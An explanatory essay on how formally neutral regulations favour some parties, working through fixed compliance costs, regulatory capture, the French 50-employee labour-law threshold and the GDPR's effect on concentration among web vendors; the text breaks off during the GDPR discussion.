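# Structural bias in regulatory design and how neutral-looking rules come to favour particular parties

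## How a rule that applies to everyone can favour some

Lawmakers write most regulations in general terms, to cover broad groups such as every employer, every new drug, or every truck above a certain weight. General wording guards against open favouritism, but it does not make the results equal. The same duty can cost one firm a fifth of its income and another almost nothing, and the second may then win the first one's customers. Economists and lawyers have both studied this pattern, under different names and for different purposes.

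A **formally neutral rule** names no party and applies by general criteria. A party here is any group with a shared stake in how the rule works, such as established firms, newcomers or workers. A weight limit on a town bridge is formally neutral because it bars any vehicle above, say, ten tonnes, whoever owns it.

A **tilt** is any difference a rule makes to how well parties fare relative to one another, justified or not. The weight limit on the bridge produces a tilt because a courier with vans can keep using the short route, while a haulier with heavy lorries has to drive round. Few people would call that unfair while the bridge is weak, and the term "tilt" does not imply that it is.

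**Structural bias** is a recurring advantage for some parties that comes from a rule's design and that the rule's purpose does not require. Suppose a town charges every food business $1,000 a year for a hygiene inspection, which takes a day at a large restaurant and twenty minutes at a coffee cart. The flat fee favours the restaurant every year, because the cart owner pays the same amount for a much shorter inspection. The fee's purpose is to fund inspections, and an hourly charge would fund them just as well. Structural bias can also favour small parties. If the council exempted carts from inspection, and carts made as many customers ill per meal as restaurants did, the rule would favour the carts.

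### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

The coffee cart's trouble has a simple general form. Let F be the fixed compliance cost, the part of the cost of obeying a rule that does not grow with the size of the firm. Let R be the firm's yearly revenue, and let v be the variable cost rate, meaning the compliance cost that does grow with the business, as a share of revenue. The firm spends F + vR on compliance. Dividing by R gives the share of revenue that compliance takes:

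share of revenue = F/R + v

With F = $2 million, and with v set at 1% for illustration, the shares come out as follows.

| Yearly revenue | Fixed part (F/R) | Total with v = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 21% |
| $100 million | 2% | 3% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 1.02% |

The variable part is the same in every row, so the entire gap of 19.98 percentage points between the smallest and the largest firm comes from F. A regulator could halve the gap by halving F. Exempting firms below a revenue threshold would remove the burden for those firms but create a new difference between firms just below the threshold and firms just above it.

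A firm with a 10% profit margin cannot absorb a charge of 20% of its revenue for long. However, few compliance costs are wholly fixed, since a large firm has more products and sites to document. Data on real compliance costs are needed to show how closely they follow the formula.

A rule can be worth having and still favour some firms over others. The economist Sam Peltzman makes this point, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He argues that large established firms bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do, and that the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to exit. But American banks had been merging for decades before 2010, so the exits alone do not show how many of them the reforms caused.

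### Capture, rivals' costs and disparate impact

Three older ideas lie close to structural bias, and people often use them as if they meant the same thing.

Regulatory capture, which concerns how a rule comes to be made, is the steering of a regulator or lawmaker towards the interests of those it regulates. In the classic statement, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He reasoned that an ordinary voter has little reason to study a policy that costs her a few dollars a year, while the industry that stands to gain has strong reason to organise, contribute money and deliver votes. He also argued that an industry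 would often rather have a rule than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it, whereas control over entry keeps them out. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new trunk carrier start since the board's creation in 1938.

Stigler tested the theory on truck weight limits, which every American state had by the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where more of the highways had a good surface. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese relay an alternative explanation, that thinly populated states would have both longer railway hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger.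 Long hauls could then go with looser limits even if legislators cared only about safety.

The objection matters beyond trucks. The fact that a rule suits a party is only weak evidence that the party wrote it. A rule is structurally biased if it favours some parties in operation, whoever wrote it. Unequal participation in rule-making may lead to a biased rule, but so may a drafter's habit of charging everybody the same fee.

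Political influence does not always serve the biggest firms. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily petroleum input, and the share fell step by step to 3.8% for the largest. Stigler thought this typical of industries with many firms, because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market.

Raising rivals' costs, by contrast, is a strategy that a firm pursues. Salop and Scheffman (1983) presented it in *Raising Rivals' Costs* as an alternative to predatory pricing, in which a large firm cuts its prices and bears losses until competitors give up. A firm that raises its competitors' production costs does not have to lose money first, and it can gain even if they stay in business.

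In one economic model, a dominant firm competes with a fringe of small firms. A measure such as a mandatory product standard raises the fringe's costs and perhaps the dominant firm's too. The fringe then produces less, and the market price rises. The dominant firm profits from the measure if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its average cost does. In the limiting case where customers buy the same quantity at any price, the price rises by the full increase in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit). If the standard adds $5 a unit for the fringe and $2 for the dominant firm, the dominant firm then earns $3 more on every unit it sells. If customers would instead stop buying at the slightest price increase, the price cannot rise, and the dominant firm earns $2 less per unit.

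A purely fixed cost reduces competition for the surviving firms by driving some small firms out and deterring others from starting. It does not push the price up directly, because it leaves the cost of one more unit unchanged.

One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is an industry-wide wage contract in coal mining, the subject of the *Pennington* antitrust case. According to the economist Oliver Williamson, the contract raised costs more for small, labour-intensive producers than for the dominant firms, which relied more on machinery. It did so even though a single wage for the whole industry is about as neutral a term as anyone could draft. Using such a contract to raise rivals' costs is a strategy that someone has to choose, but structural bias can also benefit a large firm through a rule it never asked for.

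Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employment practice that looks neutral can be unlawful, even without intent to discriminate, if it falls more harshly on people of a particular race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This doctrine is called disparate impact. *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, gives the example of an employer that rejects applicants with criminal records. The policy does not mention race, but it may exclude Black and Hispanic applicants disproportionately because of differences in arrest and incarceration rates.

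National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) sets out the doctrine's fixed order of proof. The plaintiff identifies a practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. An analyst can ask similar questions about a regulation, including whether the rule causes the difference, whether its purpose requires it, and whether another rule would work as well. The legal consequences do not carry over, because small manufacturers are not a protected class and proving a structural bias against them does not prove a breach of Title VII.

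### Compared with what?

Every rule distributes benefits and burdens, and so does the absence of a rule. In a town with no hygiene inspections, a restaurant that pays for proper refrigeration has higher costs than a competitor that does not. A claim that a rule favours someone must therefore specify the baseline for comparison, which may be no rule at all, the earlier rule, or a different rule that would protect the public equally well.

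The choice of comparison can completely change which parties a rule appears to favour, as the oil import quotas show. Compared with free imports, the quotas favoured domestic oil producers and refiners, and raised the cost of petroleum to Americans by $5 billion a year or more, by Stigler's figure. Compared with the earlier voluntary plan, they hurt the largest refineries, whose new quotas were 75.7% of their historical ones. Compared with a tariff, they favoured the refiners who held them, who received the profits of excluding foreign oil. The government defended the quotas as a way to secure domestic supply in case of war, but Stigler replied that a tariff would have done this more economically, because those profits would have gone to the treasury.

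Stigler adds that domestic producers would have liked a tariff just as well. Their advantage therefore remains in the third comparison, and anyone who accepts the defence purpose has to accept some benefit to them. That purpose does not justify the refiners' windfall, which is the part that fits the definition of structural bias.

A charge of structural bias always depends on this third kind of baseline, because the definition turns on what the rule's purpose requires. It is also the hardest comparison to make. The earlier rule left records, but the alternative rule may exist only on paper, and defenders of the current rule will say the alternative would protect people less. The other baselines help with other questions, such as who will lobby for a change, but they cannot show whether a rule is structurally biased. Carrigan and Coglianese make a related criticism of Stigler. They argue that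 he assumed a conflict between the interests of industry and the public without establishing it, although a regulation can serve both, at least relative to no regulation.

Where there is no specific rule, general law usually still applies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that statutes written for a particular technology entrench incumbents, the firms already in the market. His baseline is the general law of fraud, injury and contract, which already covers new technologies. That baseline is reasonable, but it also favours some parties. A lawsuit is expensive to defend whatever the defendant's size, so general law also imposes a fixed cost like F. Dickinson openly argues for legal restraint, and even if he is right about entrenchment, the charge of bias holds only if general law would protect the public as well as the statute does, which supporters of such statutes dispute.

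### Burdens that follow risk

Much of the disagreement about a rule's purpose is over whether the burden it imposes matches the risk. Heavier trucks do more damage to weak roads, so a state with poor roads has a reason to set lower limits, and hauliers with heavy trucks have a poor case for calling those limits biased. Texas and Louisiana, however, limited the payload to 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railway stations and allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one. A load does the same damage to the road whether the truck calls at one station or two. But the number of stations did affect competition with the railway, since a truck that served only one could not carry freight between stations. The rule named no company, but Stigler considered the railways' influence on it incontrovertible.

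Drug approval is a harder case because an unsafe drug harms patients just as badly when a small company makes it. The case for testing therefore does not weaken as revenue falls, even where F/R reaches 20%. The small company's disadvantage is large but may be wholly justified. It starts to look like bias only if a cheaper trial would catch the same dangers, or if the state could pay part of the fixed cost without lowering the standard. By the same reasoning, if risk does not fall with firm size, exempting small firms helps them at the expense of the people the rule protects.

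However, a mismatch between burden and risk is not always a bias, because regulators often cannot observe risk directly and have to use something they can measure, such as weight or revenue. A crude measure may be the best practical one available, in which case a critic has to name a better one.

### Why the answer changes with time

A rule's effects can change after it is written, even if its text does not. When a company grows from $10 million to $100 million in revenue, its fixed compliance cost falls from 20% of revenue to 2%, so the disadvantage may be temporary for a company that survives. If the cost deters someone from founding a company at all, the loss is permanent and does not appear in sales figures. Inflation can also extend a rule to smaller firms by lowering the real value of its threshold, the value above which duties apply. With inflation at 3% a year, a threshold of $10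 million in revenue will, after ten years, cover firms about a quarter smaller in real terms than the smallest it first covered.

Changes in technology and markets can make the same rule favour a particular party. Before 1925 trucks worked almost entirely within cities, so a limit on their weight would have meant little to a railway. By 1930 they carried an estimated 4% of intercity freight, and the same limit would have protected the railways from a growing competitor. Federal licensing of interstate truckers may also have favoured existing firms more as the market grew. Stigler's table shows that the number of operating carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew immensely. A licensed firm could add trucks under its existing licence, while a newcomer had to apply for one. Mergers may explain part of the decline, but growing demand would still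 have made an existing licence more valuable.

According to Dickinson, American agencies often do not revise outdated rules because procedural requirements have made rulemaking so slow and legally risky that they avoid it and use guidance documents and informal enforcement instead.

Guidance and enforcement can change quickly while a statute stays the same, and disparate impact is a current example. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, were inconsistent with the statute. On October 16, the agency submitted for review a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of those guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Twelve days later,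 its commissioners voted 2–1 to rescind their 2012 guidance on criminal records, as Duane Morris reports. Congress had not changed Title VII, and private plaintiffs can still sue. But an applicant rejected because of a blanket record check now has less reason to expect federal help, which probably matters most to applicants who cannot afford a lawyer.

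## French labour law and the 50-employee threshold

Many duties in French labour law depend on how many people a firm employs. Lesser thresholds apply at about 10 and 20 employees, but the most important is 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, list the duties that began at 50 in the years they studied. A firm of that size had to set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget) and a health and safety committee, accept a union representative if the workers wanted one, and share profits with its staff. It also had to send the Labour Ministry monthly details of its employment contracts, and it faced higher costs if it dismissed ten or more people at once.

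Fixed compliance costs give lawmakers a reason to exempt smaller firms. Staff representatives in a firm of 50 could take up to 1,080 paid hours a year for their duties, according to *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022). That is about two-thirds of a full-time job, or 1.3% of the firm's working time. The same hours would take nearly 7% of the working time of a firm with ten people, who can probably talk to the owner without an elected body. This reasoning applies less well to profit-sharing, because a firm owes its staff a payment only when its return on equity exceeds 5%. A struggling small firm would owe nothing even without the exemption, so this part of it mostly helps small firms that are doing well.

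### Why a firm might stop at 49

Suppose a firm has 49 employees, and each further worker would add €3,000 a year to its profit. Suppose also that the duties cost €200 a year per employee, and that a firm with 50 or more pays this for everyone on its staff. (Both figures are invented for illustration.)

| Staff | Gain from growing beyond 49 | Cost of the new duties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
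| 50 | €3,000 | €10,000 | −€7,000 |
| 51 | €6,000 | €10,200 | −€4,200 |
| 52 | €9,000 | €10,400 | −€1,400 |
| 53 | €12,000 | €10,600 | +€1,400 |

The firm should either stay at 49 employees or hire at least four more. In practice, each new worker usually adds less than the one before, so for some firms no larger size would be more profitable than staying at 49.

If the firm owed €200 only for each worker beyond the 49th, it would hire the 50th. Lawmakers could design a levy that way, but they could not design a works council that way, because it has to represent the whole staff.

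### From missing firms to a 2.3% tax

Garicano and colleagues looked for this behaviour in French business tax records from 1995 to 2007, which cover about 2.2 million firms a year, concentrating on some 200,000 manufacturers. In most countries, the number of firms falls with size along a power law, which forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France, the line breaks at 50 employees. More firms than expected have between 46 and 49 employees, a pattern called bunching, and fewer than expected have between 50 and 58. From about 59, the line resumes with the same slope but at a lower level.

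To turn this break into a cost, they adapted a 1978 model by the economist Robert Lucas in which people differ in managerial ability. The ablest people run firms and the others work for them. A manager of ability α with n workers produces αf(n), and each further worker adds less than the one before because the manager's attention is limited. If w is the wage, the manager's profit is

αf(n) − wn with up to 49 workers, and

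αf(n) − τwn − F with 50 or more.

F is a fixed cost, and τ is a multiplier that raises the cost of every worker, so duties that cost 2.3% of wages give a τ of 1.023. Each manager hires the number of workers that maximises profit. Managers of modest ability run firms with well under 50 workers, so the duties never apply to them. Very able managers exceed the threshold and pay the extra costs, but they hire fewer people than they would without the duties. Some managers in the middle, who would have run firms slightly larger than 49, stop at 49.

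The lower line above the gap reveals the cost per worker, since a fixed cost alone would not shrink a firm that had already decided to pay it. Let T be the number of firms at a given size above the gap, divided by the number that the line below 50 would predict. In the model,

T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

where β is the slope of the line, about 1.8, and θ measures how quickly output grows with staff. Garicano and colleagues took θ = 0.8 from earlier research, which means that doubling the staff raises output by 74%. The exponent is then −4, so a 2.3% tax goes with a T of about 0.91, or 9% fewer firms at each size.

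The estimated tax depends heavily on θ, which cannot be estimated from the size data alone. A θ of 0.5 gives a tax of 5.9%, and a θ of 0.9 gives 0.7%. When Garicano and colleagues estimated θ from data on production and productivity, they got taxes of 1.6% and 2.4%, so a figure near 2% is fairly plausible for manufacturing. *Size-based regulations and firm growth* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2017) gives estimates for other industries, ranging from 0.8% in business services to 3.5% in transport.

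The estimated fixed cost is negative, at −0.94 of one worker's yearly wage. Garicano and colleagues suggest this may be because the record-keeping the duties require also helps firms to organise their work. With a further cost of 0.023 of a yearly wage per worker, a firm of 50 bears a total of 50 × 0.023 − 0.94, or about 0.21 of one average yearly wage (some €6,700). That is 0.4% of its wage bill, compared with 2.1% for a firm of 500. The burden as a share of wages therefore rises with firm size, whereas the burden of a flat fee would fall.

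### Who gained and who lost

The duties also affect exempt firms, because larger firms hire fewer people, which pushes wages down across the economy. If wages can fall freely, the model predicts that small firms pay 1.8% less for labour and become 9% larger. For large firms the 2.3% tax outweighs the lower wage, so their labour costs rise by 0.5% and they shrink by 2.5%. Jobs move from large firms to small ones, and the total hardly changes.

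The minimum wage and union agreements keep French wages from falling freely. Garicano and colleagues assume that wages fall only 70% as far as they would in a fully flexible market, and in their model this eliminates about 140,000 jobs. They chose 70% because the model then reproduces the gap between French and American structural unemployment. That comes close to assuming that the gap has a single cause, but two other methods gave similar figures of 67% and 62%.

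In the published article, Garicano and colleagues put the loss at 1.3% of GDP with flexible wages and 3.4% with partly rigid ones. The June 2016 working paper gives the same figures in its abstract but about 1% and 3.5% in its introduction. The difference looks like rounding, since the detailed results are 1.33% and 3.45%. A larger discrepancy is that the 2017 brief presents the 3.4% as a loss of manufacturing output rather than of GDP.

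The duties that begin at 50 employees act as a tax on large firms and lower the wages their small competitors pay. Small firms are the main winners, while workers lose most and large firms lose less, so regulation does not always help large firms. The gain goes mainly to small firms that would have stayed small anyway, since an ambitious firm with close to 49 employees also faces a barrier to growth. Exempting small firms from costly procedures may serve the law's purpose, but lowering wages does not. Garicano and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone intended this result from laws meant to protect workers.

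How much workers lose depends on what they get in return. With flexible wages, employing people in less productive firms costs only 0.02% of GDP, and almost all of the 1.3% is the cost of compliance. If works councils and safety committees are worth that money to workers, little of it is wasted. Workers who valued them should accept lower pay at firms just above 50 employees, but Garicano and colleagues found no such dip in wages. *Why small isn’t always beautiful*, a plain-language account of the research from Microeconomic Insights, adds that rigid French wages could also explain this. Safer workplaces may benefit the public too, which wages would not show.

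### Firms that under-reported their staff

The main estimates use staff numbers that employers reported on their tax returns. The tax authority generally neither uses nor checks these numbers. Employers also report every employee individually to the social security system, which needs the information to calculate pensions and other benefits. Askenazy and colleagues rebuilt each firm's headcount from these individual records for 2002 to 2015, using the same definition as the tax form, and the peak at 49 employees disappeared.

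About half of firms declared fewer staff than the rebuilt count, but the share rose to about 70% once that count reached 50. Firms most often left out exactly one employee when they had 50, two when they had 51, and so on, with traces of the pattern even among firms with more than 70. Honest mistakes would not produce a declared count of 49 so regularly. Askenazy and colleagues also considered whether errors in the social-security data had blurred a real peak at 49. Such errors would make some firms near the threshold appear to over-report by exactly one or two employees, but the researchers found no such spikes.

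Under-reporting worked because other people relied on the declared number. The duty to have a works council depended on the number of full-time equivalents, which employees and outside unions could not calculate. They could see only the declared headcount, which was public. Only an auditor appointed by a works council could see all the records, so staff needed a council to prove that they were entitled to one. Among firms with a single site, the share with a council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared number reached 50, but it did not jump when the rebuilt full-time count reached 50. In one dispute over profit-sharing for 2005, France's highest civil court ruled only in 2017, after rival auditors had counted 50.31 and 49.98 employees for the same month.

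Garicano and colleagues had anticipated the objection that firms were understating their staff rather than avoiding new hires. They argued that workers are hard to hide, that France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, and that firms just below 50 employees invested more per worker, as firms avoiding new hires would. But the inspectors were looking for undeclared workers, and the workers missing from firms' reported headcounts had been properly declared to social security. A firm that understates its staff also appears to invest more per worker, so the investment data cannot separate the two explanations.

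Garicano and colleagues' best reply is that their estimate comes mostly from the lower line above 50 rather than the peak at 49, and that social-security data gave similar results. They see a break at 50 in those data, though a fainter one than in the tax data, but Askenazy and colleagues see no clear drop.

The duties still cost the owners of firms that comply. Askenazy and colleagues found that yearly profit per employee was about €6,400 in firms declaring 40 to 49 staff and €5,300 in firms above the threshold, a difference of some €55,000 for a firm of 50. They attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing, but they seem to have made an arithmetical error. They put a council's budget, 0.2% of the wage bill, at €29,000, but it comes to about €3,000 at the hourly labour cost they use. With that correction, the two duties account for about €30,000. Some €20,000 of that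 is profit-sharing, which is a transfer to workers rather than a loss to the economy.

Firms that declared 49 employees also grew as much, by the rebuilt count, as firms that declared 50 or more. This makes a loss of 3.4% of GDP hard to accept, although it does not show that the true loss is zero. Under-reporting also favours dishonest firms. An employer with 52 staff who declares all of them bears the duties, while a competitor of the same size that declares 49 can often avoid them, which harms its workers.

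### The PACTE reform

According to Askenazy and colleagues, supporters of France's PACTE law of 22 May 2019 used estimates like those of Garicano and colleagues to justify softening the thresholds. *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025) describes the changes, which took effect on 1 January 2020. The law grouped the thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 employees and moved duties that had begun at 20, such as providing a place to eat, up to 50. It extended the social-security method of counting employees to more duties, though the labour code's own method still governs staff committees and union delegates. Under the law, a firm crosses a threshold only after five consecutive years at or above it, and one full calendar year below it restarts the five-year count.

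Moving duties from 20 to 50 adds to those that begin at 50 employees, but the five-year rule delays them. The firm in the example above could now hire its fiftieth worker and keep the extra €3,000 a year for five years before the duties covered by the rule began. If it dropped to 49 every fifth year, it would never owe them. The delay hurts workers, particularly through profit-sharing, which they may receive years later or not at all. The deputies Dharréville and Monnet proposed an amendment requiring the government to report on how the new counting rules had affected profit-sharing, and wrote that both unions and employers' organisations wanted such a review.

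Mikayelyan and colleagues at France Stratégie, a policy institute attached to the prime minister, looked for effects of the reform up to 2022. In the tax returns, the ratio of firms with 50 or 51 employees to firms with 48 or 49 rose from 0.38 in 2017 to 0.52 in 2022. The five-year rule may have made employers less anxious about declaring a fiftieth worker. But the ratio began to rise before the law took effect, and since 2018 the authorities have sent firms an official headcount, which may have led them to correct their returns.

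The more reliable social-security data show no bunching just below 50 employees before or after the reform, but they do show a milder distortion that starts at much smaller firm sizes. Between 2015 and 2022, France had on average about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than a power law predicts. If all of these extra firms had grown past the threshold, the number of firms with 50 or more employees would have been 15% higher in 2018 and 13% higher in 2022. Mikayelyan and colleagues call the effect modest and warn that other causes could explain the deviation. They found no sign that firms were splitting into subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines or relying on interns and apprentices to stay small, but they lacked the data to check for outsourcing.

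The surplus was 4,828 firms in 2015 and 4,792 in 2022, so the reform had made no visible difference by then. But 2022 may be too early to judge the reform, because the pandemic disrupted hiring in 2020 and a firm that first reached 50 employees that year had not completed its five years when the data ended.

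## The GDPR's data duties and the web technology market

Unlike the French duties, which begin at a certain firm size, the main duties in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply to a village newspaper's website as well as a multinational's. The regulation took effect on 25 May 2018 and limits what organisations may do with the personal data of people in the EU. One of its best-documented effects on competition occurred among the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services.

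### What a website owes its visitors

When someone opens a web page, the browser usually also contacts several outside vendors that supply advertisements, count visitors, play videos or run the "like" button. Each vendor receives the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), and many also store a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same browser later. The GDPR treats IP addresses and cookie identifiers as personal data.

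A website therefore needs a legal basis for the processing. The GDPR lists six, but European regulators maintain that consent is the right one for websites and their vendors. To give valid consent, a visitor has to opt in after seeing a notice that lists the purposes and every company that will process the data.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020) explain in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* that a website is also responsible for its vendors. It must tell visitors about any transfer of their data to outside companies and make sure that those companies comply with the law. It can share responsibility even with a vendor whose data collection it cannot control. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this in 2019 in a case about Fashion ID, a website that carried Facebook's "like" button, but only for the steps that the two companies had determined jointly. Visitors can sue a website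 for damage caused by a vendor's violation, and the website is liable unless it proves that it was not responsible. Regulators can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the previous law, national maximums typically ranged from €12,000 to €600,000.

### How liability favours the largest vendors

Suppose, with invented figures, that a news site uses one large advertising vendor, which adds €5,000 a year to the site's profit, and five small ones, which add €400 each. Once the GDPR applies, the owner estimates that each vendor has a 1% chance per year of causing a legal problem that would cost the site €60,000, an expected annual loss of €600 per vendor. She keeps the large vendor, which still adds more than that, and drops the five small ones, which don't, although she thinks them no more likely to break the law. If she also trusts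 the large vendor's lawyers more, she has a further reason to favour it.

The €600 works like a fixed compliance cost because it takes a larger share of a small vendor's contribution than of a large one's. The large vendor's market share can grow even if it wins no new customers. If it starts with half the market and its small rivals together hold the other half, and it loses 10% of its sites while they lose 30%, its share rises from 50% to 56%.

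### The week after 25 May 2018

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, looked for this shift on more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors for EU residents fell by 15%, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

The working paper *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) covers the 2,000 most visited sites in each of the 28 EU countries, the United States, Canada and the world as a whole. The researchers opened each home page 14 times between May and December 2018, using software that appeared to be a visitor in France and recorded every outside domain the browser contacted. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, and three-quarters of the drop came within days.

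To measure concentration, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the vendors' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here, s is a vendor's percentage of all the links between sites and vendors. Ten equal vendors give an HHI of 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The HHI rose from 146 to 171, whereas it would have stayed the same if every vendor had lost the same percentage of its links. Both values are very low because the calculation groups font suppliers and advertising suppliers together as competitors. The market was more concentrated within each type of service.

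| Type of vendor | Vendors per site | HHI before | HHI a week after | Sites that kept the leader over a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24.1% | 348 | 436 | 98.9% (Google) |
| Hosting | −9.7% | 1,892 | 1,936 | 74.3% (Google) |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | 4,116 | 4,355 | 93.5% (Google) |
| Social media | −11.5% | 4,251 | 4,412 | 87.2% (Facebook) |

The last column covers sites that had used both the leading vendor and a competitor and then dropped one. The HHI for audience measurement rose by 239 points without any merger. American authorities look closely at mergers that raise it by about 100. Vendor use also fell in two small categories, customer-service tools and "native" advertisements, but these became less concentrated.

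Google's share of all links grew from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Among the remaining vendors, concentration fell by 6.2%. But Google and Facebook also lost customers. Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78.3% of sites to 72.0%, and Facebook from 49.8% to 45.0%, so by this measure the two companies gained only relative to their competitors. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices, but they cite a *Wall Street Journal* analysis suggesting that both companies' revenues grew faster in 2018 than Europe's digital advertising market. That would fit Salop and Scheffman's model of rivals' costs, though the revenue figures alone do not show that the GDPR was the cause.

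### Separating the law from other trends

Ideally, a study like this would compare sites under the GDPR with similar sites outside it. Johnson and colleagues found no clean comparison group, because American sites also have to comply if they target Europeans, and some sites changed their practices for visitors everywhere. They instead compared each site with itself before and after the deadline, so other changes at the same time may have affected the results.

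The fall in vendor use after the GDPR's May 2018 deadline is unlikely to be a coincidence. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the deadline, so a continuing trend would have hidden part of the fall. Sites that complied early would also have made the measured fall smaller than the true one. Use fell in every category except privacy-compliance tools, as one would expect from a privacy law. The best evidence comes from two later episodes. In autumn 2020 the advertising industry revised its consent framework, and in spring 2021 the French data regulator, CNIL, set its own enforcement deadline. Both times, vendor use fell and market concentration rose, which a coincidence in May 2018 cannot explain.

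Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, from May 2017 to November 2018, so they could correct for trends in the year before the law applied. Their data show what the sites loaded for an American visitor, whom the GDPR does not usually protect. Sites still reduced their connections to vendors in the short run, and Google gained market share while every other vendor lost share or stayed level. Both studies therefore find a gain for Google, whether the sites were loaded from Europe or the United States, while only one finds the small gain for Facebook.

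A law can also reduce competition by deterring new products. Among web vendors, entry and exit nearly balanced in 2018, with new vendors adding 2.03% to the number of links and departing vendors removing 1.96%. The title of a 2022 study of mobile apps by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, *GDPR and the lost generation of innovative apps*, suggests a loss of new products. The two markets may respond differently because an app's developer bears the data duties directly, while a web vendor is also affected by its customers' caution.

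### Why sites kept the largest vendors

Before the GDPR applied, economists expected consent to be the main problem. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2015), in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*, modelled consent rules and concluded that they may disproportionately help firms that offer many services. A site might also prefer well-known vendors because visitors would hesitate to approve a list of unfamiliar ones.

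Johnson and colleagues tested whether consent requests caused the rise in concentration by comparing the 14.4% of sites that used a known consent or cookie-notice tool with the rest. The HHI rose by 25 points in both groups. The researchers concluded that the websites' own choices of vendor caused the rise and that consent requests had little to do with it.

That conclusion holds for consent as sites practised it in 2018. Utz and colleagues surveyed 1,000 popular European sites that August and found none that listed its vendors in the first consent box. Other researchers found that sites often loaded vendors before asking for consent. Visitors therefore had little chance to favour vendors whose names they knew. A strictly enforced consent rule might still help large firms in the way Campbell and colleagues predicted.

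Fear of fines is another possible cause. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in an earlier version of *Privacy & market concentration*, built a model in which a site that lives on advertising expects a profit of

(1 − 0.04α)R − P

where R is its revenue, P is what it pays its vendors, and α is the probability, as the site sees it, of a fine of 4% of revenue. As α rises, the extra revenue that vendors bring is worth less to the site. The vendors with the highest costs can no longer sell at a profit, so the number of vendors falls and the market becomes more concentrated. This happens even though no vendor in the model is riskier than any other.

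However, even if a site were certain to receive the fine, the model predicts that it would cut its 14.5 vendors by only about 2% to 4%, depending on how similar their services are. The actual fall was 15%. The model leaves out the alternative maximum of €20 million, which is four years' revenue for a site that takes in €5 million a year. Fear of a penalty that large, or of lawsuits, might explain the difference.

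It is also unclear whether sites kept Google because they trusted it to comply or because they could not replace it, and Johnson and colleagues consider both explanations possible. Google and Facebook had not joined the industry's system for passing on visitors' consent choices in 2018, so sites that used them had to do extra compliance work. Most sites kept them anyway, which suggests that the value of their services mattered a great deal. The earliest court ruling on shared responsibility came on 5 June 2018, too late to drive the first week's cuts, although careful lawyers may have anticipated the rulings.

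### How much of the change lasted

By early December 2018, the average site used slightly more vendors than before the GDPR applied, and overall concentration was only 0.6% higher. The main exception was advertising, where sites still used 6.3% fewer vendors and concentration was 6.3% higher.

The recovery was incomplete. If vendor use had kept growing at 6% a year, the average site would have had about 15 vendors by then, rather than 14.6. Many vendors also never regained the customers they had lost. Only a third of the links that broke in the first week had returned by the end of the year, and most of the growth came from sites forming links with other existing vendors.

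Johnson and colleagues estimate that the spread of consent tools explains as little as 1.4% of the rebound, and that the earlier growth trend might explain about a fifth. They suggest that sites also stopped expecting penalties. Regulators did not fine websites over these practices until December 2020, when CNIL fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

The two studies disagree about cookies. Peukert and colleagues found a sustained fall in third-party cookies, which vendors set, and a sustained rise in first-party cookies, which the website sets. Johnson and colleagues found that the number of vendors using third-party cookies fell and then recovered, as did the total number of vendors. The results may differ because one study observed websites from the United States and because of the correction for earlier trends, but the disagreement leaves some doubt about how much the GDPR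 changed tracking in the long run.

### Whether less sharing required more concentration

Defenders of the GDPR can reply that less data sharing was the aim. The principle of data minimisation requires firms to limit the personal data they process, and a site that drops two vendors does so by sharing its visitors' data with fewer companies. They can also argue that vendors have no right to keep their customers.

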